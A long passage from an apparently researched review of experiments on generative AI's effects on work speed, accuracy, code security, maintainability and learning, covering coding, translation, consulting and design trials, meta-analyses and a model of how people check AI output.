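The two experiments probably disagree largely because their tasks differed. Perry's participants mostly needed to know which library or method was safe, and someone who pastes in a working answer may never read the documentation that would have warned them. In the C experiment, many of the bugs were slips that the students also made without help. The AI group wrote 60 percent of the lines in their programs themselves, and those lines contained 63 percent of the bugs. The one C task in Perry's experiment showed no clear harm either, although participants there copied none of the model's output.

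The conditions differed too. Sandoval's students had two weeks and received short suggestions inside a program they were already writing, while Perry's participants had two hours and could request whole solutions. Both experiments are too small to show which difference mattered most.

Both used models older than ChatGPT, and *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure code suggestions had already fallen from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. The rates above therefore don't show how often people using current models produce insecure code. The overconfidence may last longer, because a program can work every time its author tries it and still be insecure.

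### Whether another programmer can extend the code

In GitHub's 2024 quality study, reviewers judged whether code looked maintainable. *Echoes of AI*, by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, tested maintainability more directly by having programmers modify code that others had written. In late 2024, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 75 new participants one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Nearly all participants in both phases were professional programmers.

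In the first phase, the median time was 30.7 percent lower with AI, and the researchers estimate a saving of 55.9 percent for people who habitually used AI. But they didn't assign AI at random. To discourage cheating, they let people choose whether to use it, so AI enthusiasts made up the AI group. Some of the saving may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

In the second phase, it made no significant difference whether the original author had used AI. The new programmers took about as long with either kind of program and felt about as productive. Their finished code had similar test coverage (the share of the code that automatic tests run) and similar scores on CodeHealth, a measure that falls when code shows known signs of being hard to change. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

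This is good evidence against a large loss of maintainability but not against a moderate one. The researchers aimed for 256 completed tasks but got 151. With 75 people in the second phase, they would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation about 43 percent of the time, and one of 0.2 standard deviations about 83 percent of the time.

Random assignment also made the groups comparable only in the second set of programmers. If people who like AI write better or worse Java than people who don't, their programs would differ for that reason as well. The researchers adjusted for participants' self-rated Java skills, which deals with part of the problem. Most maintenance trouble builds up over many changes, but this feature was so small that some participants called the task trivial, so the code had little chance to become tangled.

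*Echoes of AI* also describes a more favourable experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues at ANZ Bank. About 100 participants solved Python exercises 42.3 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, and their code had fewer bugs. But the exercises were self-contained, and the bank didn't fully disclose its methods.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

A programmer who delegates a task to AI may miss the practice needed to check such work later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. A random half were allowed to use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on the library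 without AI.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent. The published p-value and effect size imply a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points for the difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need when a model writes the code. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

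The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The trial was too small to rule out a time saving of around a quarter. AI may have saved so little because using it took time. Some participants asked as many as 15 questions, or spent over 30 percent of the available time writing them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

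| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated all the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Used it repeatedly to fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
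| No AI (control group) | 25 minutes | 67% |

People who delegated everything to AI finished about 22 percent sooner than the control group but scored 28 points lower. Those who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, and took almost as long. The people who used AI to fix their errors did worst on both speed and score. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by running into errors and solving them without help, which would explain why people who left that step to AI scored so low.

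These comparisons between patterns are much weaker evidence than the overall gap. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Each of the six patterns also had only four or five people on average, so the 86 percent could easily be luck.

### Better marks and worse recall among students

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain during the work and a similar loss afterwards. First-year students at the University of New South Wales had up to 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search without AI features. The results below cover 55 of the 59 participants.

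| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding score (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The coding score came from automatic tests, so AI improved accuracy here as well as speed. Bergh and colleagues didn't test the difference in time for significance, but given the spread they report, the 32 percent saving is very unlikely to be due to chance. They left out one student who had ChatGPT but never used it and three who never reached the last problem, so their comparison isn't quite intention-to-treat.

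The quiz that tested recall mixed general programming questions with questions about the students' own solutions, including one that asked for a line of code they had submitted. Straight afterwards, 85 percent of the control group could give one accurately, compared with 48 percent of the AI group. Students who had pasted in ChatGPT's answer might barely have read it, so forgetting a line shows that they weren't engaged with the task, but not that they had become worse at programming.

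The AI group also spent a third less time on the material. Per minute of work, it recalled slightly more than the control group (2.5 percentage points against 2.2). This comparison is rough because students knew some of the answers beforehand, but the AI group may have remembered less mainly because it finished sooner. Bergh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of using AI.

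### An experiment in which AI improved learning

In their essay experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave all 211 undergraduates the same 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Straight afterwards, everyone took a knowledge test without AI. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the group offered AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. About 70 percent of those offered AI used it, so the gain among users was probably nearer 10 points.

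The students came back a week later and worked without AI. Those who had been offered it the first time scored 3.9 points higher on a new test (0.21 SD) and wrote better essays (0.24 SD). These later gains are uncertain because a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.27 SD, though adjusting for earlier scores can narrow it. This version reports that graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, whereas the earlier results showed little effect.

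In one programming experiment, Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could. In the other, Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and their pay depended on how well they did. These students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching, and a smaller share writing, than those without it. The legal trial that found no loss of comprehension after AI use had also told students to check the AI's summary and ask about anything unclear.

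The subject may also matter, because a student can learn how carbon capture works from a good explanation but needs practice to learn how to find an error in a program. No experiment has yet tested both kinds of material with the same instructions, so the relative importance of subject and instructions is unknown.

How students used AI in the essay experiment fits the pattern among the programmers. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 percent of AI users as working with the tool, 9 percent as having it do the work and 27 percent as doing both. Students who had AI do the work submitted better first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. But that group was probably only about seven people, and they chose to work that way.

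AI explanations can also make reading code harder without the reader noticing. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs, some with help from Google's Gemini and some without. A small motor vibrated against the students' skin every few seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower reactions indicate that the main task is taking more attention. Reactions were 11.2 percent slower with AI, but students didn't rate the work as more demanding. Quiz scores were close to the maximum with or without AI, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra effort improved understanding of more difficult code.

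### Agent-written code in public projects

Experiments lasting an hour or two can't show what happens to a project after months of AI use. Researchers have studied this using public GitHub records, where nobody assigned the tools at random, and their results seem to conflict.

He and colleagues compared changes in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, the editor most participants used in METR's first trial, with changes over the same period in projects that didn't. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as a large but temporary increase in the speed of development, and lasting increases of 30 percent in automatic warnings about the code and 41 percent in its complexity. An earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues found that warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent after projects adopted coding agents.

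In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 written by people. A program searched the added code for eight kinds of warning sign, such as a password written directly into the code. It could analyse about a quarter of the pull requests, and found at least one sign in 2.9 percent of those from agents and 4.6 percent of those from people.

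The agents differed more from one another than they did as a group from people. Within 90 days of a change by OpenAI's Codex agent, 6.1 percent of the affected files had an edit labelled as undoing earlier work, compared with 11.5 percent after human changes and 14.5 percent after changes by the agent Devin. Such an edit may have undone some other change to the same file, so these rates are only a rough guide to failures. Claude Code's pull requests had warning signs 9.5 percent of the time, but they were also about eight times the typical size, so there was more code in which a warning sign could appear.

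These findings can all be true, because a single change can be free of suspicious patterns and still make a project harder to follow, especially if it adds unneeded code. Complexity and warnings also tend to grow with the amount of code, so part of the increase that He and colleagues found may come from programmers writing more code.

Neither kind of study can establish what would have happened without AI. Kraishan suggests that programmers may give agents the small, clearly described jobs, which would make agents look safer than people even if they were worse at the same work. In the Cursor study, comparing adopters with other projects removes differences that stay constant over time. But teams may adopt a new tool just when they are about to expand or rewrite their software, and complexity would then have risen anyway.

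Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for ways to limit the damage. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53 percent in those without shared instruction files for AI and by 27 percent in those with them. The files may help by giving agents a project's rules. But teams that write them may also be more careful in general, or use better models, and the researchers present the link only as a hypothesis to test.

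Researchers could settle the question about single changes by randomly choosing which of a project's tasks go to an agent, much as METR did with individual programmers, and counting the faults that turn up over the following year. Gradual tangling of the code would be harder to study this way, because people and agents would be building on each other's work in the same files. Researchers would have to randomise whole projects instead, and few teams would agree to have their way of working assigned at random for a year.

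## Do better models save more time? Trials that assign different models at random

Most of the best-known trials used models released between 2022 and early 2025. Comparing their results by date doesn't show whether better models save more time, because the tasks and the people changed along with the models. For example, METR's programmers had much stronger models than the freelancers who built the toy web server, but they were also experts working on large projects they knew well.

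Researchers can separate these influences by randomly assigning different models to people in the same trial and keeping the tasks, pay and graders the same for everyone. But comparing 13 models and a control group splits the participants 14 ways, which leaves fewer people in each group. Researchers therefore fit one trend across all the models, usually against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model.

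### Translators with 13 models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 models with 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The texts were single paragraphs, including an economics abstract, a parliamentary question about the harvest and a passage of fiction. Participants translated one text without AI as a baseline, then five more with a model or alone. They earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation that three experienced translators rated at least 6 out of 7 on average. The graders could earn a bonus for agreeing with one another.

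Translations took an average of 414 seconds with a model and 601 without, a saving of 31 percent. The control group did only 108 of the 1,500 tasks, so the interval around that estimate is wide, roughly 15 to 48 percent.

Merali reports that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent. That figure is the estimated saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time of 414 seconds. Analysing the logarithm of time instead, which describes the typical task, gives about 9 percent (interval 2 to 15). The published standard errors do not appear to allow for each translator doing several tasks, so the true interval is probably wider.

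Grades also rose, by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Graders who know both languages can compare a translation with its source, so these grades probably reflect accuracy better than grades for a business email do. But Merali does not publish a separate count of mistranslations.

Better models seemed to help slow translators most. Those who had taken longer than the median on the baseline text saved 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, while the others saved 4.9 percent. Merali appears to have divided both groups' savings by the same overall average of 427 seconds. If the slow group took longer than that average and the fast group took less, the percentages exaggerate the gap. In seconds, the savings were about 90 and 21, and the difference is statistically significant.

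### Consultants, data analysts and managers

In a second paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant had one of 13 models or none. Most came from Prolific, and screening excluded about 90 percent of applicants. Tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if a grader with more than five years' experience in the field scored it at least 5 out of 7.

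Having any model raised grades by 0.6 points. The effect on time was much less clear. People with AI finished an estimated 2.4 minutes sooner than the control group, which averaged 26.7 minutes, but the interval runs from 6.2 minutes saved to 1.4 minutes lost.

Merali emphasises earnings per minute, which rose by 81 percent without bonuses and 146 percent with them. Neither figure is a good guide to hours saved. Averaging each person's earnings per minute gives very fast people a lot of influence, as averaging productivity did in the second legal trial. Someone who earns $15 in 26.7 minutes makes 56 cents a minute, but the control group averaged 98 cents because some members finished very quickly.

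The percentages are also too high because their base is too low. The 81 percent figure divides a gain of 56 cents by 69 cents, which appears to be the statistical model's prediction for one reference task. The gain is 57 percent of the control group's actual average, 98 cents. The same correction reduces the 146 percent figure to 79 percent.

Merali also divided the tasks into two types. "Agentic" tasks needed several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The others involved analysis and writing. The models worked in a text chat with little access to tools, so participants had to do most of the steps in the agentic tasks themselves.

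| | Analysis and writing | Agentic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes saved with any model | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Rise in grade with any model | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Rise in earnings per minute, with bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Time saved per year of newer release date | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| The same, adjusted for participants' background | 10.5% | 9.6% |

The only statistically significant difference between the two types for any model is in earnings (p = 0.043). The difference in the yearly trend nearly disappears after adjustment. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI saves less time on work with several steps. They also don't show how well newer agents, which can operate software themselves, would do.

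### Better models, same grades

On the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had graders score answers that the models produced alone. Those scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People who worked with the models averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. They improved on the weakest models' answers, which scored 3.3 to 3.7, but scored lower than the strongest models did alone.

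Merali concludes that users limit what they get from a strong model. Participants had good reason to use the model's answer, because submitting one that scored 6 would have doubled their pay. But it's unclear from the experiment where the quality was lost. People may have edited good answers badly, given the model only part of the instructions, or ignored it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, participants' texts scored about the same as raw ChatGPT output.

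Translators' grades did improve with better models. A plausible but untested explanation for the difference is that a translator can paste in the whole source text, while a consultant has to explain the problem and choose which documents to include, so more can go wrong before the model answers.

### What an 8 percent trend means

The headline result of the second experiment is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent. It comes from a coefficient of −0.0069, the change in the logarithm of task time for each month by which a model's release date is later. For models released a year apart, the predicted times differ by a factor of

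e^(−0.0069 × 12) = e^(−0.083) ≈ 0.92.

A task that takes 25 minutes with the older model would therefore take about 23 with the newer one. The interval runs from a saving of 0.5 percent a year to 15 percent, so the task could take between 21.3 and 24.9 minutes with the newer model.

Even this modest trend may not reflect progress between models. Merali counts months from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and places the control group at month zero. If all 13 models saved exactly 10 percent of the time, the control group's longer times at month zero would still tilt the fitted line downwards, and newer models would seem to save more time than older ones.

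The analysis of training compute avoids this problem because it leaves out the control group. The table gives the estimated effect of ten times more compute in both experiments, with 95 percent intervals.

| Outcome | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on a typical task | −9% (−15 to −2) | −6% (−16 to +6) |
| Grade out of 7 | +0.25 (0.19 to 0.31) | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.27), analysis and writing only |
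| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.19 (0.04 to 0.33) | +$0.22 (−0.20 to 0.64) |

The two time estimates are compatible, but only the translators' is statistically significant. Merali subtracts the compute estimate from the overall trend to attribute 56 percent of the yearly saving to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. The data don't support a split that precise, because the compute effect could be zero or larger than the whole trend.

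Extending the trend to later models adds uncertainty. The translation experiment covered just over two tenfold steps in compute, and Merali uses the trend to forecast the effect of models about five steps beyond the largest one tested. The time saved also can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely, because at 51 seconds per step, a 414-second translation would take no time after about eight steps.

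Merali uses the second experiment to forecast that AI will raise American productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The calculation starts from the 81 percent gain in earnings per minute and adds five years of 8 percent savings. The forecast would be about 16 percent if it started from the corrected gain of 57 percent, and about 8 percent if it started from the average time saving.

The time people spend writing instructions and checking answers also limits how much time a better model can save. Someone who spends 3 minutes on instructions and 12 on checking needs at least 15 minutes for an hour-long task, however good the model is. Lijo calculates from OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, that review time alone would limit GPT-5 users to 3.6 times their unaided speed if they reviewed every answer.

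People may check less as models improve, which would raise that limit. In Lijo's theoretical model, a worker who knows how often the AI is wrong keeps checking until more checking would take longer than it saves. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if found and ten hours to put right if missed. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to less than one. But the share of finished work with an error stays at 0.85 percent, because the worker uses the whole improvement to save time. Errors in finished work become rarer only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85 percent, where checking is no longer worth the time. Nobody has tested this prediction on people.

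### Programmers with weaker and stronger models

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming problems as they could. Participants worked alone or with one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. A solution counted as complete only if it passed hidden tests, so the recorded times are for working code. Participants earned $15 regardless of performance.

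People without AI averaged 400 seconds per problem. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds and the larger of two CodeLlama models saved 64, while the smaller one added 10. Only the GPT-3.5 saving is statistically significant. The control group could not use Google or other outside help, so AI may have saved more time in this trial than it would for a programmer with a web browser.

Time saved was not proportional to the models' test scores. Among people using chat, those with the larger CodeLlama needed 22.8 percent less time than those with the smaller one, although the larger model scored only 19 percent higher on a standard coding test. GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users saved only a further 8.3 percent (interval from 11.2 percent slower to 24.6 percent faster). GPT-4o users were no faster than GPT-3.5 users, but this comparison is weaker because Mozannar and colleagues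 added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment.

No model significantly changed how many problems people solved. AI users took 26.3 percent less time on data-rearranging problems but 11.4 percent more on interview-style algorithm puzzles.

Most evidence about later coding tools comes from studies without random assignment, which are open to selection effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub programmers and compared adopters of AI tools with similar programmers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 40 percent with code completion, by 140 percent once programmers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with autonomous ones. The effect on software releases was much smaller. In four large app stores, they found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use. They attribute the gap between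 commits and releases to steps that still depend on people.

### Tools from 2026

A search of preprints posted since July 2026 found no randomised trial of a model released since mid-2026. The largest model in the translation experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and the second experiment covered models released by the end of 2025. METR's follow-up included newer coding agents but gave no reliable estimate. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested recent tools, but only one assigned people at random, and neither compared models.

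The randomised study, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), tested Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 50 designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app with or without the tool. Moderators stopped the clock only when the result matched a reference picture, so the times include correcting visible mistakes.

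| Task | Time saved with AI | Effect on completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a dark version of a page | 4.5% (not significant) | +1 point (not significant) |
| Add an option to a menu | 27% | +1 point (not significant) |
| Create a comment panel that opens on a click | 32% | +20 points |
| All three tasks weighted equally | 20% | +7 points (not significant) |

Total time fell by 27 percent, because the comment panel took longest and had the largest saving. Product managers saved 35 percent of their total time. Designers saved 17 percent by one calculation (p = 0.049) and a non-significant 8 percent by another.

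The times cover only completed tasks. AI raised the share of product managers who finished the comment panel by 38 percentage points, so the control average probably leaves out more slow workers, making the measured saving too small. But all four researchers work for Figma, and participants rated the quality of their own designs. Participants also copied a supplied picture, so the task left out much of a designer's job, such as deciding what the page should look like.

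The other study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), had no control group, so it can't show how much time AI saved. Its 20 participants were data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers at one technology company. All used the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave.

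Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to create a substitute. In pilot tests, the agent built it from the same information it then used for prediction, a mistake called label leakage. If "likely to leave" is defined as "works long hours", for example, a program given the hours will predict it almost perfectly but reveal nothing about who leaves.

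Fifteen participants produced a working model, and 11 of those models had the mistake. None of the 11 people noticed it, and four of them were among the eight participants with the most data-science expertise. The researchers chose a task that they knew would mislead the agent, as in the BCG trial, so this isn't a typical error rate. But it shows that people can still miss a serious mistake in a newer agent's work, even when the instructions hint at it.

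Experts could explain their work better than novices, scoring 51 percent to the novices' 22 percent on questions about it, though three of the eight experts scored zero. But the experts' solutions were less complete, because more of them spent the time exploring the data and questioning the agent's choices. Across all participants, those who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of it.

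People who said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because the study had 20 participants and made many comparisons. A randomised trial could test the delegation hypothesis by telling some participants to inspect each step and others to let the agent finish first.

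## What the trials share and where they differ

The table sorts the main trials by how access to AI affected accuracy. It leaves out trials that mainly tested learning. A minus sign means people needed less time with AI.

| Trial and tool | People and task | Time with AI | What researchers checked | Accuracy with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergh and colleagues, ChatGPT | 55 students, short C problems | −32% | Automatic tests | Better |
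| Haslberger and colleagues, ChatGPT | 1,041 adults, a reading passage and two other tasks | Less on all three | Answers about the passage | Better |
| GitHub, Copilot | 202 programmers, part of a web server | Not published | Ten tests | Better |
| Peng and colleagues, Copilot | 95 freelancers, toy web server | −56% | Twelve tests | No clear change |
| Mozannar and colleagues, seven models | 243 people, short programming problems | −20% with GPT-3.5 | Hidden tests | No clear change |
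| Schwarcz and colleagues, o1-preview and Vincent AI | 127 law students, six assignments | −12 to −37% on five | Accuracy scores, invented sources | Mostly no clear change |
| Stewart and colleagues, Figma Make | 100 designers and product managers, changes to an app | −20% | Match with a picture | No clear change |
| Becker and colleagues, mainly Cursor | 16 programmers, their own projects | +19% | Time spent on fixes after review | No clear change |
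| Sandoval and colleagues, Codex | 58 students, a program in C | Not compared | Severe security bugs | No clear change |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 | 373 consultants, brand problem | −18 to −30% | Right or wrong recommendation | Worse |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, GPT-3.5 search | 90 people, comparing cars | Less | Right or wrong choice | Worse when the tool was wrong |
| Perry and colleagues, Codex | 47 people, security problems | Not compared | Security mistakes | Probably worse |
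| Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT | 453 professionals, short business texts | −40% | Grades | Unmeasured |
| Li and colleagues, ChatGPT | 379 people, essays and stories | Less for essays | Grammar, coherence | Unmeasured |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 | 59 law students, four assignments | −22% | Grades | Unmeasured |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 | 385 consultants, shoe problem | −25% | Grades | Unmeasured |
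| Merali, 13 models | 300 translators, single paragraphs | −31% | Grades | Not separated from style |
| Merali, 13 models | Over 500 consultants, analysts and managers | −9%, not significant | Grades | Unmeasured |
| Paradis and colleagues, Google's tools | 96 engineers, one realistic task | −21%, not significant | Tests that all code had to pass | Unmeasured |
| Cui and colleagues, Copilot | 4,867 programmers, ordinary work | 26% more tasks a week | Builds, reviewers' approval | Unmeasured |
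| Dillon and colleagues, Microsoft 365 Copilot | 7,137 office workers, ordinary work | −11% on email | Activity logs only | Unmeasured |
| METR (2026), coding agents | 57 programmers, their own projects | −4 to −18%, not significant | Nothing comparable | Unmeasured |

Nine of the 22 rows compare both time and accuracy. In eight of those nine, people worked faster with AI. Among those eight, accuracy rose in two, fell in two and showed no clear change in four. Accuracy fell when the researchers had picked questions because the model got them wrong. It rose on tasks that ChatGPT could probably do better than most participants could alone. People often submit the model's answer with few changes, so their work is about as accurate as the model is on that task. Whether AI raises or lowers accuracy in a trial therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

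A finding of "no clear change" in accuracy is weak evidence that AI did not increase mistakes, because several of these trials were too small to detect a moderate rise. The two largest trials, with about 12,000 people in total, did not measure accuracy.

### What averages across studies show

A meta-analysis combines results from many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, by Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, pools 16 estimates for programmers from 14 studies. The average effect is 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58), but it varies widely between kinds of study.

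| Estimates | Number | Average effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | No |
| Higher risk of bias | 10 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Lower risk of bias | 6 | 0.08 | No |

The last two rows use the researchers' ratings of how much design flaws could have distorted each study's result. Common flaws were participants not following their assignment and study plans not being registered in advance. The gap between the two ratings could still be due to chance (p = 0.089).

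The differences between the trials overlap so much that nobody can tell which one matters. All seven laboratory estimates have a higher risk of bias, and all six lower-risk estimates come from companies or open-source projects. The laboratory studies also all recorded time, while most of the others counted output. The laboratory gains may be larger because the tasks were simpler, the studies were weaker, or the studies measured time rather than output.

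Measuring effects in standard deviations also complicates matters, because the same time saving gives a smaller effect when people's times vary more. Suppose AI cuts a 60-minute task by 12 minutes. If people's times typically vary by 15 minutes, the effect is 0.8 standard deviations, but if they vary by 60 minutes, it is only 0.2. Programmers' weekly output varies widely, so a gain that would matter to an employer can look small on this scale.

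Maier and colleagues estimate that 99 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The typical difference between settings, about 0.47, is larger than the average effect. Whether a study took place in a laboratory, a company or an open-source project accounts for about 36 percent of this variation. The tool, the programming language and the participants' experience showed no clear influence, but 16 estimates are too few to rule one out. The researchers had also planned to compare types of task and underlying models, two of the most obvious explanations. They dropped both because they found no meaningful way to group the tasks and several studies didn't name the exact model.

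They also added the studies to the average in order of publication. The average settled at about 0.33 instead of rising as models improved, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of the gains. This is weak evidence because nine of the 11 estimates with a listed model used GPT-3.5 or something older, so the trend mostly compares old tools with each other. Three of the four studies from 2025 took place in open-source projects, where the average effect was smallest. A running average also changes slowly: if 15 studies average 0.30 and a sixteenth finds 1.00, the average rises only to 0.34. Merali's experiments are a better test because they randomly assigned models of different strength, and they found modest gains in speed.

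None of these 16 estimates measures accuracy. The researchers separately pooled 11 estimates of AI's effect on students' programming exam results and found an average effect of 0.14 (interval −0.18 to 0.47). Students who could use AI in the exam did much better than the control group (0.76), but those who had used it only while learning did not (−0.06).

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, covered many more kinds of work, from advertising design to customer support. They collected 45 studies, 41 of which reported enough detail to express the results as percentages. Their preferred estimate is that using AI for a task raises productivity on it by 16.7 percent (interval roughly 11 to 22). Twenty of the studies give a percentage in their abstracts, and those figures average about 33 percent, so a reader who relies on abstracts will probably expect too much.

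The less precise studies also tend to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The estimated average gain depends on how the analysis corrects for this. It falls to 7.4 percent if the distortion grows in proportion to a study's imprecision, but stays at 16.7 percent if the distortion grows with the square of the imprecision. Coupé and Wu prefer the second correction, but the choice is uncertain enough that a range of 7 to 17 percent describes the evidence better than 17 percent alone.

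The estimated gain is 22.5 percent for measures of quantity, such as speed or the number of items produced, and 8.0 percent for measures of quality. The gain in quality is not distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two gains is not significant either. The quality measures include the creativity of a story and the usefulness of a design, so the 8 percent figure is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

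This meta-analysis includes about a dozen of the trials in the table, so it does not independently confirm the table's results. It also appeared in May 2025, before Becker and colleagues reported a slowdown.

An average like this is a reasonable first guess for a task that nobody has studied, and a good reason to doubt that the early tools usually doubled people's output. A manager can't use it to predict the effect on a particular team, because the effect varies between settings by more than its average size. The studies also don't represent work as a whole, since researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to set and grade.

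### Four explanations for the differences

One possible explanation is that some tasks were better defined than others. Participants got complete instructions for the toy web server, which produced the largest saving. The maintainers in METR's first trial relied on unwritten knowledge, and AI slowed them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models working alone on realistic assignments from 44 occupations. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5's work got worse.

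The BCG brand problem was also clearly defined, yet more consultants got it wrong with GPT-4 than without it, so a clear question doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Clear definition explains the time savings better than it explains the errors.

People's knowledge of the work also seems to matter. Coupé and Wu counted 26 papers that reported who gained most. People with less skill or experience gained most in 16 of them, the answer depended on the measure in six, and strong performers gained as much or more in four. Knowing the particular job may matter more than general experience. Google's engineers were experienced but worked on unfamiliar code, and they probably saved time. AI slowed METR's programmers most on the kinds of task they knew best. Four of the most expert participants in the study by Ma and colleagues missed a serious flaw in the agent's work, although expertise should help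 people notice mistakes.

The most convincing explanation for the differences in accuracy is how easily people can see errors. When automatic tests showed whether a program worked, AI users generally did as well as the control group or better. More mistakes got through when nothing drew attention to them, as with the brand problem and many of the security flaws in code that otherwise worked. The highlighting experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues directly supports this explanation. But visibility matters less when the model is usually right. Accuracy rose on the British reading questions even though nothing marked wrong answers.

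The evidence on stakes is weakest, because none of these trials randomly varied the consequences of a mistake. Maintainers whose names were on the code appear to have taken longer in order to keep up its quality, while consultants advising a fictional client worked faster and made more errors. That fits the idea that people check more when mistakes matter to them, but the groups also differed in their tools, tasks and knowledge. Noy and Zhang did vary the reward for a high grade, and it made little difference to the time saved.

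The web server task and METR's projects differ in all four of these ways, so comparing the two trials can't show which explanations are correct. Researchers would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by giving all participants the same task and telling only half of them that they would lose their pay for a wrong answer.

### A model of checking

Lijo describes mathematically how speed and errors are connected. Someone using AI writes instructions, waits for a draft, checks it and fixes any mistakes they find, so the time spent on instructions and checking limits the speedup even when drafting is almost instant.

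The amount of checking is a choice. In the model, a draft contains a mistake with probability *q*. If there is one, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find. If κ is five minutes, someone has a 63 percent chance of finding the mistake after five minutes, 86 percent after ten and 95 percent after fifteen. Each further minute of checking therefore achieves less than the one before.

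With the same costs as in the earlier example of improving models (10 minutes to fix a mistake, 600 if it gets through), finding a mistake saves 590 minutes. At any moment, another minute of checking finds about a fifth of the mistakes that remain. It is worth the time as long as

(share of drafts with an unfound mistake) × 590 ÷ 5 is greater than 1.

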